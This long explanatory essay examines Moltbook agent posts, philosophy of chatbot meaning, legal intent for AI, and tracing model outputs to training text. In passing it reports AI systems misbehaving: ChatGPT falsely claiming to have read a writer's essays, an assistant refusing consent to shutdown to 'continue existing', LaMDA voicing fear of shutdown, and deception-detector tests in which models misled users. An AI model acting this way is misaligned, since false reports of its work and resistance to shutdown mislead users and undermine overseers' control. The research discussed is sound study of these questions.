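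Even when an agent did write a post, a person had usually told it what sort of agent to be. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an agent's personality, memory and schedule in text files and loads them each time the agent wakes. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that the owner, by writing these files, settles what the agent believes, how it talks and which topics it takes up. OpenClaw also comes with a ready-made personality file, and Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, quotes how it begins: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." An agent that loads this and then posts about becoming someone has an obvious nearby source. (Lewis read the file some months after the posts, so the wording in January may have differed.)

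Owners' accounts support this picture. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues interviewed eleven owners for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026). One had given his agent theology, slug biology and an invented pseudo-religion. Another had set his to write about food affordability, then widened the subject to finance when its replies became repetitive. In a survey of 53 owners whose agents stood out, 52.8% had supplied their own material and 45.3% had given the agent a persona.

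Lai and colleagues also asked owners to pass some questions on to their agents. One agent, asked how its owner had shaped its activity, replied that "the shape is his, but the voice is mine". The researchers caution that such answers reflect how owners had configured their agents to describe the relationship, so the reply is weak evidence of who wrote the posts. Moltbook also keeps no record of whether an owner drafted or edited a post.

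An agent "left alone" is therefore one that nobody prompted to write a particular post, but it may still be repeating its owner, the OpenClaw template or the agents around it.

### Telling people from agents by the clock

Li tried to find the agents left alone by looking at when they posted. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more, and Li reasoned that posts made on waking should come at regular intervals, whereas a person prompting an agent would do so at odd times. For each account with at least five posts, Li listed the gaps between successive posts, discarded any under a second, and calculated the coefficient of variation:

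CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ average gap

Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2. Gaps of half an hour, half an hour, one hour and 14 hours also average 4 hours, but give a score well above 1. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted often enough to get a score.

| CoV | How Li interprets it | Share of scored accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Agent running by itself | 15.3% |
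| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Person intervening | 54.8% |

These percentages depend heavily on the assumption that an agent left alone posts regularly, which there is good reason to doubt. An agent wakes on schedule but then decides whether to post. Suppose it posts with probability p each time it wakes, independently of its earlier choices. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time scores about 0.71 and falls in the unclear group, even if no human has intervened. To score below 0.5, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its wakings.

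The site's shutdown may have caused a bigger error. Moltbook went offline after the security breach, for 44 hours by Li's account, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. Li mentions no correction for this. If an agent posted sixty times, every four hours except for one 48-hour gap in the middle when the site was down, its score would be about 1.2. Li's rule would then count this perfectly regular agent as one with a person intervening. The problem affects only accounts that posted both before and after the shutdown, but it could partly explain why Li found far more regular accounts, between 39 and 48%, in short periods after the restart. Li notes that short periods also make accounts look more regular.

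Li had no posts of known authorship to check the method against, so relied on the shutdown for validation. Owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and takes this as confirmation that accounts with people behind them came back first. Elsewhere, though, Li says that the regular agents resumed first because they needed no attention from their owners, and counts that as support for the method too. The two claims contradict each other, and a check that the method would pass with either result can't validate it. The scores also showed no clear relation to promotional language or to the kind of person who owned the account. Li acknowledges that the paper took less than three weeks, with a great deal of help from AI tools, and that errors may remain.

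Other researchers found irregular timing in accounts that were plainly automated. *Form Without Function* (2026) looked at the hundred most active accounts that were still running near the end of its data and classed 99 of them as irregular. Most acted every few minutes or faster, and the busiest had a median interval of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions. This doesn't directly conflict with Li's result, because the analysis covered comments as well as posts. Li excluded comments because agents can make them at any moment in response to others. Lewis adds that an agent left alone might post irregularly because, for instance, its owner's laptop shuts down or the owner runs out of paid computing time.

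Lewis therefore looks for speed instead of regularity. An account called eudaemon_0 posted two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, less than a thousandth of a second apart, which is faster than anyone can type. Such a test can show that a program sent the text, though slow posting would not show that a person did. It also doesn't show what the program was doing, and an automatic account can still be carrying out a person's plan. Li describes four accounts that produced 131,399 comments, nearly all on a single day, and attributes them to one person's spam script.

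### The posts that made the news

Li also traced six viral themes, including consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans. For each, Li searched for the earliest post with certain keywords, checked how regularly its author posted, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown. No theme began with an account that posted at clearly regular intervals, and Li concludes that the posts behind the headlines were mostly human performances.

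The finding is weaker than it sounds. Li could score the first author for only four of the six themes, and only 15.3% of all scored accounts were regular. If we picked four scored accounts at random, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none was regular. So we would get this result about half the time even if regular accounts were just as likely as others to start a viral theme.

The decline after the shutdown is more suggestive. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of the total to 0.06%, as we might expect if people had been prompting them and some did not return. But the phrase "my human", which agents used for their owners, also fell to about a quarter of its earlier share, even though Li traces it to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested posting about "something you helped your human with". Themes can evidently fade for reasons other than people no longer prompting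 them.

The earliest post about consciousness shows how hard it is to judge a single case. It discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li considered it consistent with careful writing by a person, but language models also write such posts easily. The post seems to be by an account called Dominus, since Lewis mentions a Dominus post titled "Error Correction is Everywhere". On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. If this is the same account, it was running automatically that day, although its owner could still have asked for that particular post.

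Dates can sometimes rule out a source more firmly than style can. Lewis points out that the models then in use had finished training before Moltbook existed, so anything an agent wrote about Moltbook before 5 February must have come from its files, its owner or the site, not its training text. The argument doesn't apply to what agents wrote about consciousness, because people had been writing about that for centuries.

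The most helpful test would be the kind that xAI ran on Grok. A researcher could delete the line about becoming someone from an agent's files, or hide the other agents' posts from it, and see whether it still wrote about its inner life. The Moltbook researchers had only the posts and what owners were willing to tell them. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which examines identity claims on the site, limits its conclusions to the text because the researchers had not checked which accounts were non-human.

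### How far the agents copied one another

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, collected 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from Moltbook's first three and a half days and found that 34.1% of the messages were exact duplicates. The seven most common texts, several of which advertised cryptocurrency, appeared 9,639 times. That is about 7.5% of the messages, although Holtz gives the figure as 16.1%. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found in a separate collection that 51.2% of comments and about a fifth of posts were exact duplicates.

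One script can post the same text thousands of times, so duplicates don't necessarily mean that agents copied one another. Holtz's other figures suggest that something like this happened. After exact duplicates were removed, only 0.2% of the sampled pairs of messages shared more than half their words. If agents had been rewording each other's posts, there should have been many more near-copies.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) tested for copying more directly, in about 700,000 posts left after removing one large spam campaign. The researchers looked for texts containing requests for agents to pass them on. They found clusters that at first looked like successful contagion, but one account or a few had written most of the posts in each. When those accounts stopped, new posts soon stopped too. A text spreading from agent to agent should have kept appearing after its first author stopped posting it.

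Ideas did travel in other forms. On 29 January, an agent called AI-Noon, which worked for a Muslim household in Singapore, explained the *isnad*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars use to check whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. Within hours eudaemon_0 was using AI-Noon's religious vocabulary, and it later applied the isnad to computer security, as a way to check who had written and inspected a piece of software. Lewis found 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts that used the word. Of these, 69% named neither agent, 1,431 named eudaemon_0 and only 34 named AI-Noon. Someone who read one of the later posts could easily have thought that the agent posting it had come up with the idea.

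In this case eudaemon_0 seems to have both copied and reasoned. Under a post claiming that 90% of Moltbook's agents ran on the same language model, it told AI-Noon that a longer chain of narrators adds no corroboration if every narrator is the same scholar using the same methods. It used a borrowed idea to draw a conclusion about a new case, which it could not have done by echoing alone, though a person or the training text might have supplied that step.

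The point also applies to Moltbook. Li counted 14,783 posts and comments there that touched on consciousness, but they are not 14,783 independent reports, because agents that run on the same model and start from the same template may write similar things without having read each other.

For the same reason, growing similarity would not prove copying. Lai and colleagues followed agents for several weeks and found that each agent's output became less varied. Agents also came to resemble one another slightly more, but the researchers could no longer be sure of this when they compared older and newer agents in the same week. In an earlier study that Lewis cites, Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou found that agents did not steadily grow more alike, but the study covered only the first twelve days.

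Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, faced a similar difficulty in August 2026 when they examined messages and transcripts from a large group of agents involved in an incident. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they inferred that the motive was to understand how a test was scored. The difficulty is that an aim many agents state may have started with only one of them.

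## "Madrid is the capital of Spain": whether a chatbot's sentence asserts anything

Asking where an agent got its stated aim assumes that the agent has stated one. Some philosophers would dispute that a chatbot states anything, even a simple fact. Suppose someone asks Anthropic's chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain, and it correctly answers "Madrid is the capital of Spain". *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) begins with this exchange and separates the question of what the sentence means from the question of whether Claude means anything by it.

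### What the words mean and what the speaker means

Sentence meaning is what the words express under the conventions of the language. Speaker meaning is what the speaker is trying to get across. They usually coincide, so it takes a mishap to show the difference. In an example from Stone and Stojnić, a doctor wants a nurse to give Mary, who he thinks is in Room 9, her medicine at six. He looks at his watch, which shows four, points at the room and says "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. If the nurse gives Jane the medicine at seven, the nurse has done what the doctor said but not what he meant.

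In the tradition that the philosopher Paul Grice began in 1957, what speakers mean is more basic than what words mean. To mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect the hearer, for instance by giving her a belief, partly through her recognising that intention. Grice hoped to explain the meaning of words and sentences through such intentions, and later philosophers have used them to settle which word someone has uttered or whom "she" refers to.

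It is hard to find a suitable intention behind Claude's sentence. Developers tune chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores possible replies by how much human raters would probably like them. Stone and Stojnić point out that the scores apply to texts, and nothing guarantees that they favour any particular message. A reward model might favour the word "yes", and a chatbot tuned with it could then respond to "I think it's Barcelona" with "Yes, it's Madrid".

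Three claims cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful sentences, a sentence is meaningful only if its producer has a communicative intention, and chatbots have no such intentions. Philosophers disagree about which is false.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case that a chatbot's words lack meaning. In their thought experiment, two people live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph along an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying itself. It manages small talk well, and when the remaining islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, it can send back the sort of praise it has often overheard.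 Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

Bender and Koller take meaning to be a relation between the form of words and what someone intends to convey with them. They argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn that relation. The 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, which Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, argues that a language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, and that people who see familiar words can't help taking them as somebody's message. If the model means nothing by its words, their sense of having understood it is an illusion. On this view, a person who reads Claude's answer supplies the meaning herself, as people do for the parrot that says "that's red".

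Stone and Stojnić object that this makes it hard to say what chatbots get wrong. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces it had not opened. When she asked whether it was actually reading them, it replied that it was, "every word", and quoted lines she had not written. Anyone who calls that reply false has accepted that it means something. A sceptic could say instead that ChatGPT produced text that English speakers tend to take as a claim to have read the essays. Stone and Stojnić find this wording cumbersome. They also object that if a sentence means something only when it matches an intention, then the doctor's instruction meant nothing, and the nurse who followed it was under an illusion.

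The doctor is a weaker example than he looks, because he did mean something, even though he failed to say it, and he was certainly trying to speak English. A sceptic could accept that words sometimes differ from what the speaker intended and still insist that there must be some intention behind them. A full reply must explain how words could have meaning when whoever produced them intended nothing.

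### How "Madrid" could refer to Madrid

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, offer part of such an account, about reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. They imagine ants whose trail in the sand happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" while a logic student called Luke texts the same words to a friend. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

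Yet Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, and it was wrong. If his word "Peano" referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel, and his text would be true. The word refers to Peano because Luke took it from people who took it from others, in a chain that leads back to the man himself. Similarly, someone who can't tell elms from beeches may point to an elm and say "This is a beech". She is wrong, which shows that her word "beech" still refers to beeches. Philosophers call this view externalism, and it owes most to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

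The text that Claude learned from has the same kind of history. Some of the people who wrote about Madrid had lived there, and others had read or heard about it from someone who had. Claude's "Madrid" may therefore refer to the city, even though Claude has never been there. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. For its word to refer, a model would have to belong to the community whose use of "Madrid" goes back to the city, and belonging may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. They leave open whether a model can have such an intention, but they warn against demanding more of a model than of a small child, whose words do refer.

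They end with a thought experiment that closely resembles the octopus. Izzy grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the world is a screen of text. He learns to use it and sends messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would presumably say that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. But they may think so because Izzy is human and seems to want to get out.

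Both sides could also be right, because they ask different questions. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts, while Bender and Koller ask whether the octopus could learn what the word means. Even if all its words referred, the octopus would still be unable to help someone fend off a bear.

Stone and Stojnić go further and drop the requirement of intention. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false about rats and would lose the point in a quiz, even though he never intended to use that word. On their account, what he said counts as the word "rats" because an unconscious process selected it from the words he had acquired from other speakers.

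A language model also selects from words it acquired from other people's usage. English has two words spelled "racket", one for sports equipment and one for a loud noise. During training, the model's internal representation of the first shifts to predict neighbours like "tennis" and "serve", while its representation of the second shifts to predict "din" and "banging". Stone and Stojnić cite experiments suggesting that trained models keep such senses apart. Once a system has selected a word, the conventions of English give that word its meaning, much as the rules of chess make a program's output a move.

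The hard cases for this view are words like "she" and "that", whose reference changes with the occasion. Most philosophers think the speaker's intention settles what such a word refers to. Stone and Stojnić think rules of the language do, and they give this example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her", even though the speaker obviously meant Thatcher. The example shows only that intention can't always override a rule. If all of a chatbot's pronouns are to refer, Stone and Stojnić need the stronger claim that rules are enough to settle reference in every case.

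Stone and Stojnić describe meaning of this kind as a low bar. Even a program that mindlessly stitched together passages from other people's texts would produce meaningful sentences, as does the lobby robot when it echoes a passer-by. "The lift is broken" means the same whether the robot or the passer-by says it, and it is false if the lift works. People can therefore check whether a chatbot's sentences are true without first deciding whether it has a mind. But because an echo is as meaningful as a reasoned answer, this kind of meaning doesn't help them tell the two apart.

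### Going the whole hog

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that chatbots do have intentions. They start from something anyone can observe, which is that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it correctly. They then argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows things believes them. They add that answering is an action, that actions require intentions, and that having intentions means having goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". If they are right, and the same is true of Claude, then Claude asserts that Madrid is the capital of Spain because it believes it.

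The argument is stronger than its conclusion may suggest. People credit one another with minds on this sort of evidence, without inspecting anyone's neurons. The way a chatbot works doesn't imply that it is just autocomplete, which is the usual objection. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also money. A chatbot's blunders don't settle the matter either, because children also make things up and give bizarre answers, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

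Its weak point is the first step. Visitors to von Osten's courtyard also saw a horse that seemed to understand questions and answer them, and the same connections would have led them to conclude that it knew arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever allow that strong contrary evidence could in principle overturn an inference from action to intention. Pfungst found such evidence about the horse by running trials that could have gone either way. A chatbot's fluent answers are a reason to run similar trials, but they can't replace them. Stone and Stojnić object separately that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would consist of.

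### Who answers for the sentence

Even if Claude's sentence is meaningful and true, nobody may have asserted it, because there is nobody to hold to account for it. The essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) describes how people hold a speaker to account. A person who tells others that Madrid is the capital of Spain stakes some of her reputation on it. Her listeners remember how often she has been right and on which subjects. They can ask what she means by "capital" and how she knows, and trace her claim to its source.

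When several people agree, as with the Moltbook posts about consciousness, it matters whether they are relying on the same source. In the essay's example, Carol calls Alice a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but both are relying on Eve. Text from a language model usually can't be traced to a source like Eve, and according to the essay it is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", with nobody behind it to question.

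The philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn reach a similar conclusion in "AI Assertion". They think that a system can assert things only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those it deals with can sanction it. In their view, a model that has only learned to predict text doesn't meet the first condition. One that developers have trained further to give correct answers may meet it, but it still can't assert anything if nobody can sanction it.

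One objection is that chatbots can be questioned about what they say. Claude can explain why it said "Madrid", and it may defend the answer or apologise if someone disputes it. Researchers also keep detailed records of how often each model is right. But a thermometer can have a record of accuracy too, and nobody holds it to account. The apologies may also be just more text. When Guinzburg caught ChatGPT out, it wrote "I owe you a full, honest response here" and explained that it could usually read essays on the site Medium but had more trouble with Substack. It had not read the ones on Medium either. A person who did this would lose Guinzburg's trust and would probably mind. OpenAI may have lost a customer, but it is hard to say what ChatGPT itself lost.

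### The voice, the author and the principal

The sociologist Erving Goffman had terms for situations like this. In *Forms of Talk* (1981), he divided the speaker into three roles. The animator voices the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the one whose position the words state. In conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. A press secretary who reads out a speechwriter's text on behalf of a president is only its animator.

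A bot that reads out a message is only its animator. If Ana has a voice assistant read "Madrid is the capital of Spain" to her son, Ana is the sentence's author, because she composed it, and its principal, because she has to take it back if it is wrong. Tay was also only an animator whenever a user dictated a post, and a user who didn't mean the words was their author but not their principal.

A bot that summarises a page chooses much of the wording, so it is an author as well. The position it states is supposed to be that of whoever wrote the page, but a summary can misstate that position in a way that reading aloud can't. Suppose a historian writes that Philip III moved the Spanish court to Valladolid in 1601 and that it returned to Madrid five years later, and the bot condenses this to "Valladolid is the capital of Spain". The historian never held that position, and the bot's task was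 only to pass on hers, so the sentence has an animator and an author but seems to have no principal.

When Claude answers from its training, there is no page whose writer could be the principal. Claude voices the sentence and in some sense composes it, though "composes" may be too generous for a sentence people have written as often as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Cappelen and Dever would make Claude the principal as well. Those who think that assertion requires accountability would look for a person or company to hold accountable, and Anthropic is the obvious candidate, since it trained Claude to give accurate answers and sells access to them. But nobody at Anthropic decided that Claude should say this about Madrid. Stone and Stojnić contrast chatbots with the automatic signs at railway stations, whose designers decided in advance what to display in each situation. The railway plainly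 takes responsibility for "The 9.15 is late", while a chatbot company takes responsibility for its product in a looser way and often warns customers that it makes mistakes.

A user can also become the principal. If she copies Claude's answer into her own article, her readers will hold her to it, and she can't excuse a mistake by saying Claude wrote it. *LLM-generated text is not testimony* adds that this would be true even if language models turned out to have minds, because their text still wouldn't be *her* testimony. The roles are hardest to sort out when one name covers several of them, as when the @grok account published both the chatbot's posts and the company's apology for them.

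### Words with no actions to check them against

If Claude is the principal and means what it says, it should also be able to lie, by saying "Barcelona" while believing that the answer is Madrid. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, explain why that would be hard to establish in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in taking a practical view of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief.

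Such predictions rest on what an agent believes, wants and does. Someone who knows two of these can often work out the third. Suppose a man who wants a job tells a rival that their interview is in Barcelona, then buys himself a ticket to Madrid. From his wanting the job and buying that ticket, we can infer that he thinks the interview is in Madrid, and so that he lied to his rival.

If a chatbot that only talks says "Madrid" in one conversation and "Barcelona" in another, an observer has no separate action, such as buying a ticket, to show which it believes. Observers can safely assume that an animal wants food and safety, but researchers still dispute what desires a language model has, if it has any. The observer must then infer both beliefs and desires from words alone, and many combinations would fit.

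A model's apparent beliefs change with the conversation. Researchers often establish what a model believes in one setting, then count it as lying if it says something different in another. Smith and colleagues give several examples where this method is unreliable. In one widely used test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to play a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the president asked about it. Gemini assured the president that everything was secure, which would be scored as dishonest. But it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, as in a short story, so it may have been writing fiction.

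Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from a different company. In the test scenarios, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing, but it was very hard to get it to stop claiming to be Qwen. They suspect that the instruction had changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but honest.

In another case, a user told the model Gemma that a correct answer would help him build a bioweapon and that it must reply with a single letter. Gemma gave the wrong letter, then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plan. Someone who wanted to deceive him would be unlikely to add that explanation. These models date from 2025, but the difficulty doesn't depend on how capable a model is, because a more capable model still only produces words.

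Smith and colleagues suggest that agents might be easier to judge because they act as well as speak. If a travel agent program told a customer that her embassy was in Barcelona while booking her a train to Madrid, an observer could compare its words with the booking. The booking is also text that the model produced, but it has consequences that a remark doesn't. Even so, natural settings allow more rival explanations. The program might be following a misleading habit from training by reflex, as an opossum plays dead, without any view about what the customer will come to believe. To find out, a researcher would have to vary what the customer already knows and see whether the program's behaviour changes.

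### Intent as courts assign it

Courts can't wait for philosophers to settle what chatbots believe. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that they don't need to, because the law has never judged intent solely by what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (Virginia, 1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and behaviour had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious. The doctor's nurse could defend herself on similar grounds.

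American statutes already allow "electronic agents" to make contracts without a human watching. The decision to use the system for business counts as the intent. Courts also convict corporations of crimes that require intent, although a corporation has no mind of its own.

Gervais and Nay would extend this to AI. They think courts should treat a system's conduct as intentional when doing so serves a particular legal purpose, and they list five factors to weigh: how far the system chose its own means, whether it kept pursuing a goal when it met obstacles, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and whether the setting is risky or the users vulnerable. A system might meet the standard for a civil claim but not for a criminal charge.

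Some of these factors are evidence of purpose in the ordinary sense. Gervais and Nay ran fifty trials in which agents met repeated failures, and they report that no agent drifted from its goal, even when it gave up on the task. Fifty trials is a small sample. If the true rate of drift were as high as 6%, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no cases. But this persistence is behavior we can compare with what an agent says, and a chatbot that only talks doesn't provide any.

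The other factors have little to do with purpose. If nobody can explain why a system acted as it did, its victim will struggle to prove that anyone was at fault, and that may be a good reason to make her case easier to bring. But the lack of an explanation doesn't suggest that the system acted on purpose. Nor is a chatbot more likely to have intentions because its users are children. Gervais and Nay accept that the factors "do not establish intent metaphysically". A court's finding that a chatbot acted intentionally would therefore be poor evidence that the chatbot believed or wanted anything.

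Gervais and Nay argue that finding intent in an AI system would not make it a legal person under another name, because the finding would apply to one area of law at a time and give the system no rights. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies that developed the system, deployed it, built it into other products or chose to rely on it. They compare this to the rule that makes employers liable for what employees do at work.

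Lawyers also use the word "principal", to mean the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Gervais and Nay would always look for a human or corporate principal. Suppose a travel company's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her visa office is in Barcelona, and she misses her appointment in Madrid. Under their proposal, the company could not escape liability by arguing that its chatbot has no beliefs about Spain.

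## "I would like to continue existing": tracing a statement to its training text

A court can hold a company responsible for its chatbot's words without asking where they came from, but that question is harder to avoid when a chatbot talks about itself. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a user told an early version of Anthropic's assistant that the experiment was over and it was time to shut the assistant down, then asked for its consent. The assistant refused, saying that it would prefer "to continue existing and learning" and that it enjoyed living.

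The request for consent suggests that a refusal is possible, but the user had said nothing about enjoying life, so that idea more likely came from the training text. Grosse and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had spliced its answer together from passages in that text or had drawn on it more generally.

### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to find out whether a passage contributed to an answer is to train the model again without it. Doing this for every passage would be impossibly expensive. An influence function, a tool that statisticians have used since the 1970s, gives an estimate without retraining. It estimates how the probability of a particular answer would change if one training passage had slightly more weight:

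influence of passage z on the answer = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and f(θ) is the logarithm of the answer's probability. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the passage z, which measures how badly it predicts the passage. ∇ gives the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter increases. H is the curvature of the average loss over all the training text, or roughly how sharply that loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. If there are N training passages, dividing the influence by N gives the approximate change in f from adding one more copy of z.

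Suppose a model has a single parameter. Increasing it raises f at a rate of 2 and lowers the loss on the passage at a rate of 3, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −2 × ¼ × (−3) = 1.5. It is positive because the change that helps the model predict the passage also makes the answer more likely. If the curvature were 40, the influence would be only 0.15, because the same change would raise the loss on the rest of the training text more steeply.

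The largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied had 52 billion parameters, so H would have had about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. They used an approximation that treats the model's layers separately.

### Bishops and a lonely computer

For a model with 810 million parameters, the twenty most influential passages had almost nothing in common with the shutdown conversation except short strings of words. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that were used to "existing under their own authority". Another argued that an Israeli government had no right "to continue existing".

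The results for the 52-billion-parameter model were very different. The most influential passage was a scene from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*, in which the computer Hal tells the crew who are about to leave it behind that it enjoys working with human beings. The next most influential was about a man dying of thirst in a desert, face to face with a snake. These passages share few words with the assistant's answer, but both concern someone facing an end or a farewell.

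In Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, the researchers also translated the conversation into Korean and Turkish and measured how much the same ten English passages influenced the translations. The influence was almost absent in the smallest model and grew with model size. Shared words can hardly explain the influence of English passages on Korean text.

To check whether the method could detect copying, Grosse and colleagues gave the model six famous passages to complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address. Each time, the most influential training passages contained the famous words. For the assistant's ordinary answers, the researchers found no clear case of a copied sentence, and no single passage accounted for most of the influence. They concluded that the model was imitating its training text at a high level of abstraction. If so, the shutdown answer echoed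 a theme, much as Grok seems to have copied the tone of a thread without its words.

The rival explanation is that the model worked out that it could not achieve its aims if it were switched off. Grosse and colleagues would then have expected the influential passages to involve complex plans, but they found none that did. They call this weak evidence against the explanation, because a model could have learned to plan from many passages, none of which stood out.

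Another of their experiments suggests that what a model takes from a passage can depend on its wording. They invented a first President of the Republic of Astrobia, Zorald Pfaff, and estimated how much various passages would help the model complete a sentence with his name. Passages that mentioned the presidency before the name had a strong influence. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less, and deleting everything about the presidency did not reduce it. A person who understood the sentence could use it in either direction. Grosse and colleagues caution that full training might teach a model to do so in ways their estimate misses.

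The estimates themselves are also open to doubt. The researchers calculated influences for the model as it was before it was further trained to be a good conversationalist, so they could not have detected anything that later training contributed. They searched only a fraction of the training text, and they checked their estimates against the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, not against retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they did poorly in most settings. One reason they give is that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. The scene with Hal is therefore a good lead, but we don't know whether the assistant would have agreed to the shutdown if it had never been trained on Clarke's novel.

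### Looking up the words

Influence functions require access to both the model and its training text, which outsiders rarely have. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations in which the company's chatbot LaMDA claimed to have feelings and to be afraid of being switched off. Google rejected his conclusion that LaMDA was sentient. The training text was not public, so nobody outside the company could search it for the source of LaMDA's claims.

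The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, which for one model is about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches all of this text for word sequences from a model's reply. In one example, a longer answer from OLMo included the words "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair."

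The program first looks for the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training text. Starting at "The", it gets as far as the comma after "Fair". Starting at "space", it gets no further, so it discards the second stretch because it lies inside the first. No stretch may run past the end of a sentence. The program looks phrases up, as if in a dictionary, in an index that sorts every position in the training text by the words that follow, so it doesn't have to read trillions of tokens each time.

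Next, it discards the more ordinary stretches. It multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, about one for every twenty tokens of the reply. If "for" made up 1% of the training text and "the" 5%, "for the" would have a product of 0.0005. The sentence about the Space Needle has a far lower product because it is longer and contains rare words such as "needle".

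The program then fetches up to ten documents for each remaining stretch. It joins overlapping stretches and combines extracts from the same document. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that favours documents sharing distinctive words with the user's question and the model's reply. A history of the 1962 fair would probably rank above a quiz containing the same sentence. The search takes about four and a half seconds on average.

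A match proves only that the words were in the training text, and Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the model got them from there. In another of their examples, OLMo correctly gave 210 as the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10 while solving a competition problem. The same line of calculation appears in its training text. But anyone who does the calculation correctly gets 210, so the match doesn't show whether OLMo calculated the answer or remembered it, the same problem we had with the lobby robot whenever the passer-by was right.

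### How often models copy

Short matches also happen by chance. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) looked up sentences that did not occur in a model's training text. On average, these sentences still shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the training text, and the longest shared stretch was 49 tokens. The paper therefore measured copying by counting stretches of at least 50 tokens. The sentence about the Space Needle is much shorter than that, so the match is weak evidence that OLMo copied it.

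They tested three models whose training text is public, using several kinds of prompt and about 10,000 outputs for each. The ranges below cover four combinations of model and training dataset.

| What the model was given | Outputs with a copied stretch of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4 to 0.9% |
| A sentence on a subject close to the training text | 1.4 to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0 to 13.6% |
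| No prompt | 1.9 to 41.4% |

When prompted with an everyday sentence, the models produced a long copied stretch in fewer than one output in a hundred. Without a prompt, they copied far more in most cases, but most of the long stretches were text such as software licences, computer code and standard notices, which appear many times on the web. Grosse and colleagues also found that recitation was rare in Anthropic's models. These results may not apply to chatbots, because none of the three models had received the further training that makes a chatbot. The everyday sentences came from a public collection, not from real users.

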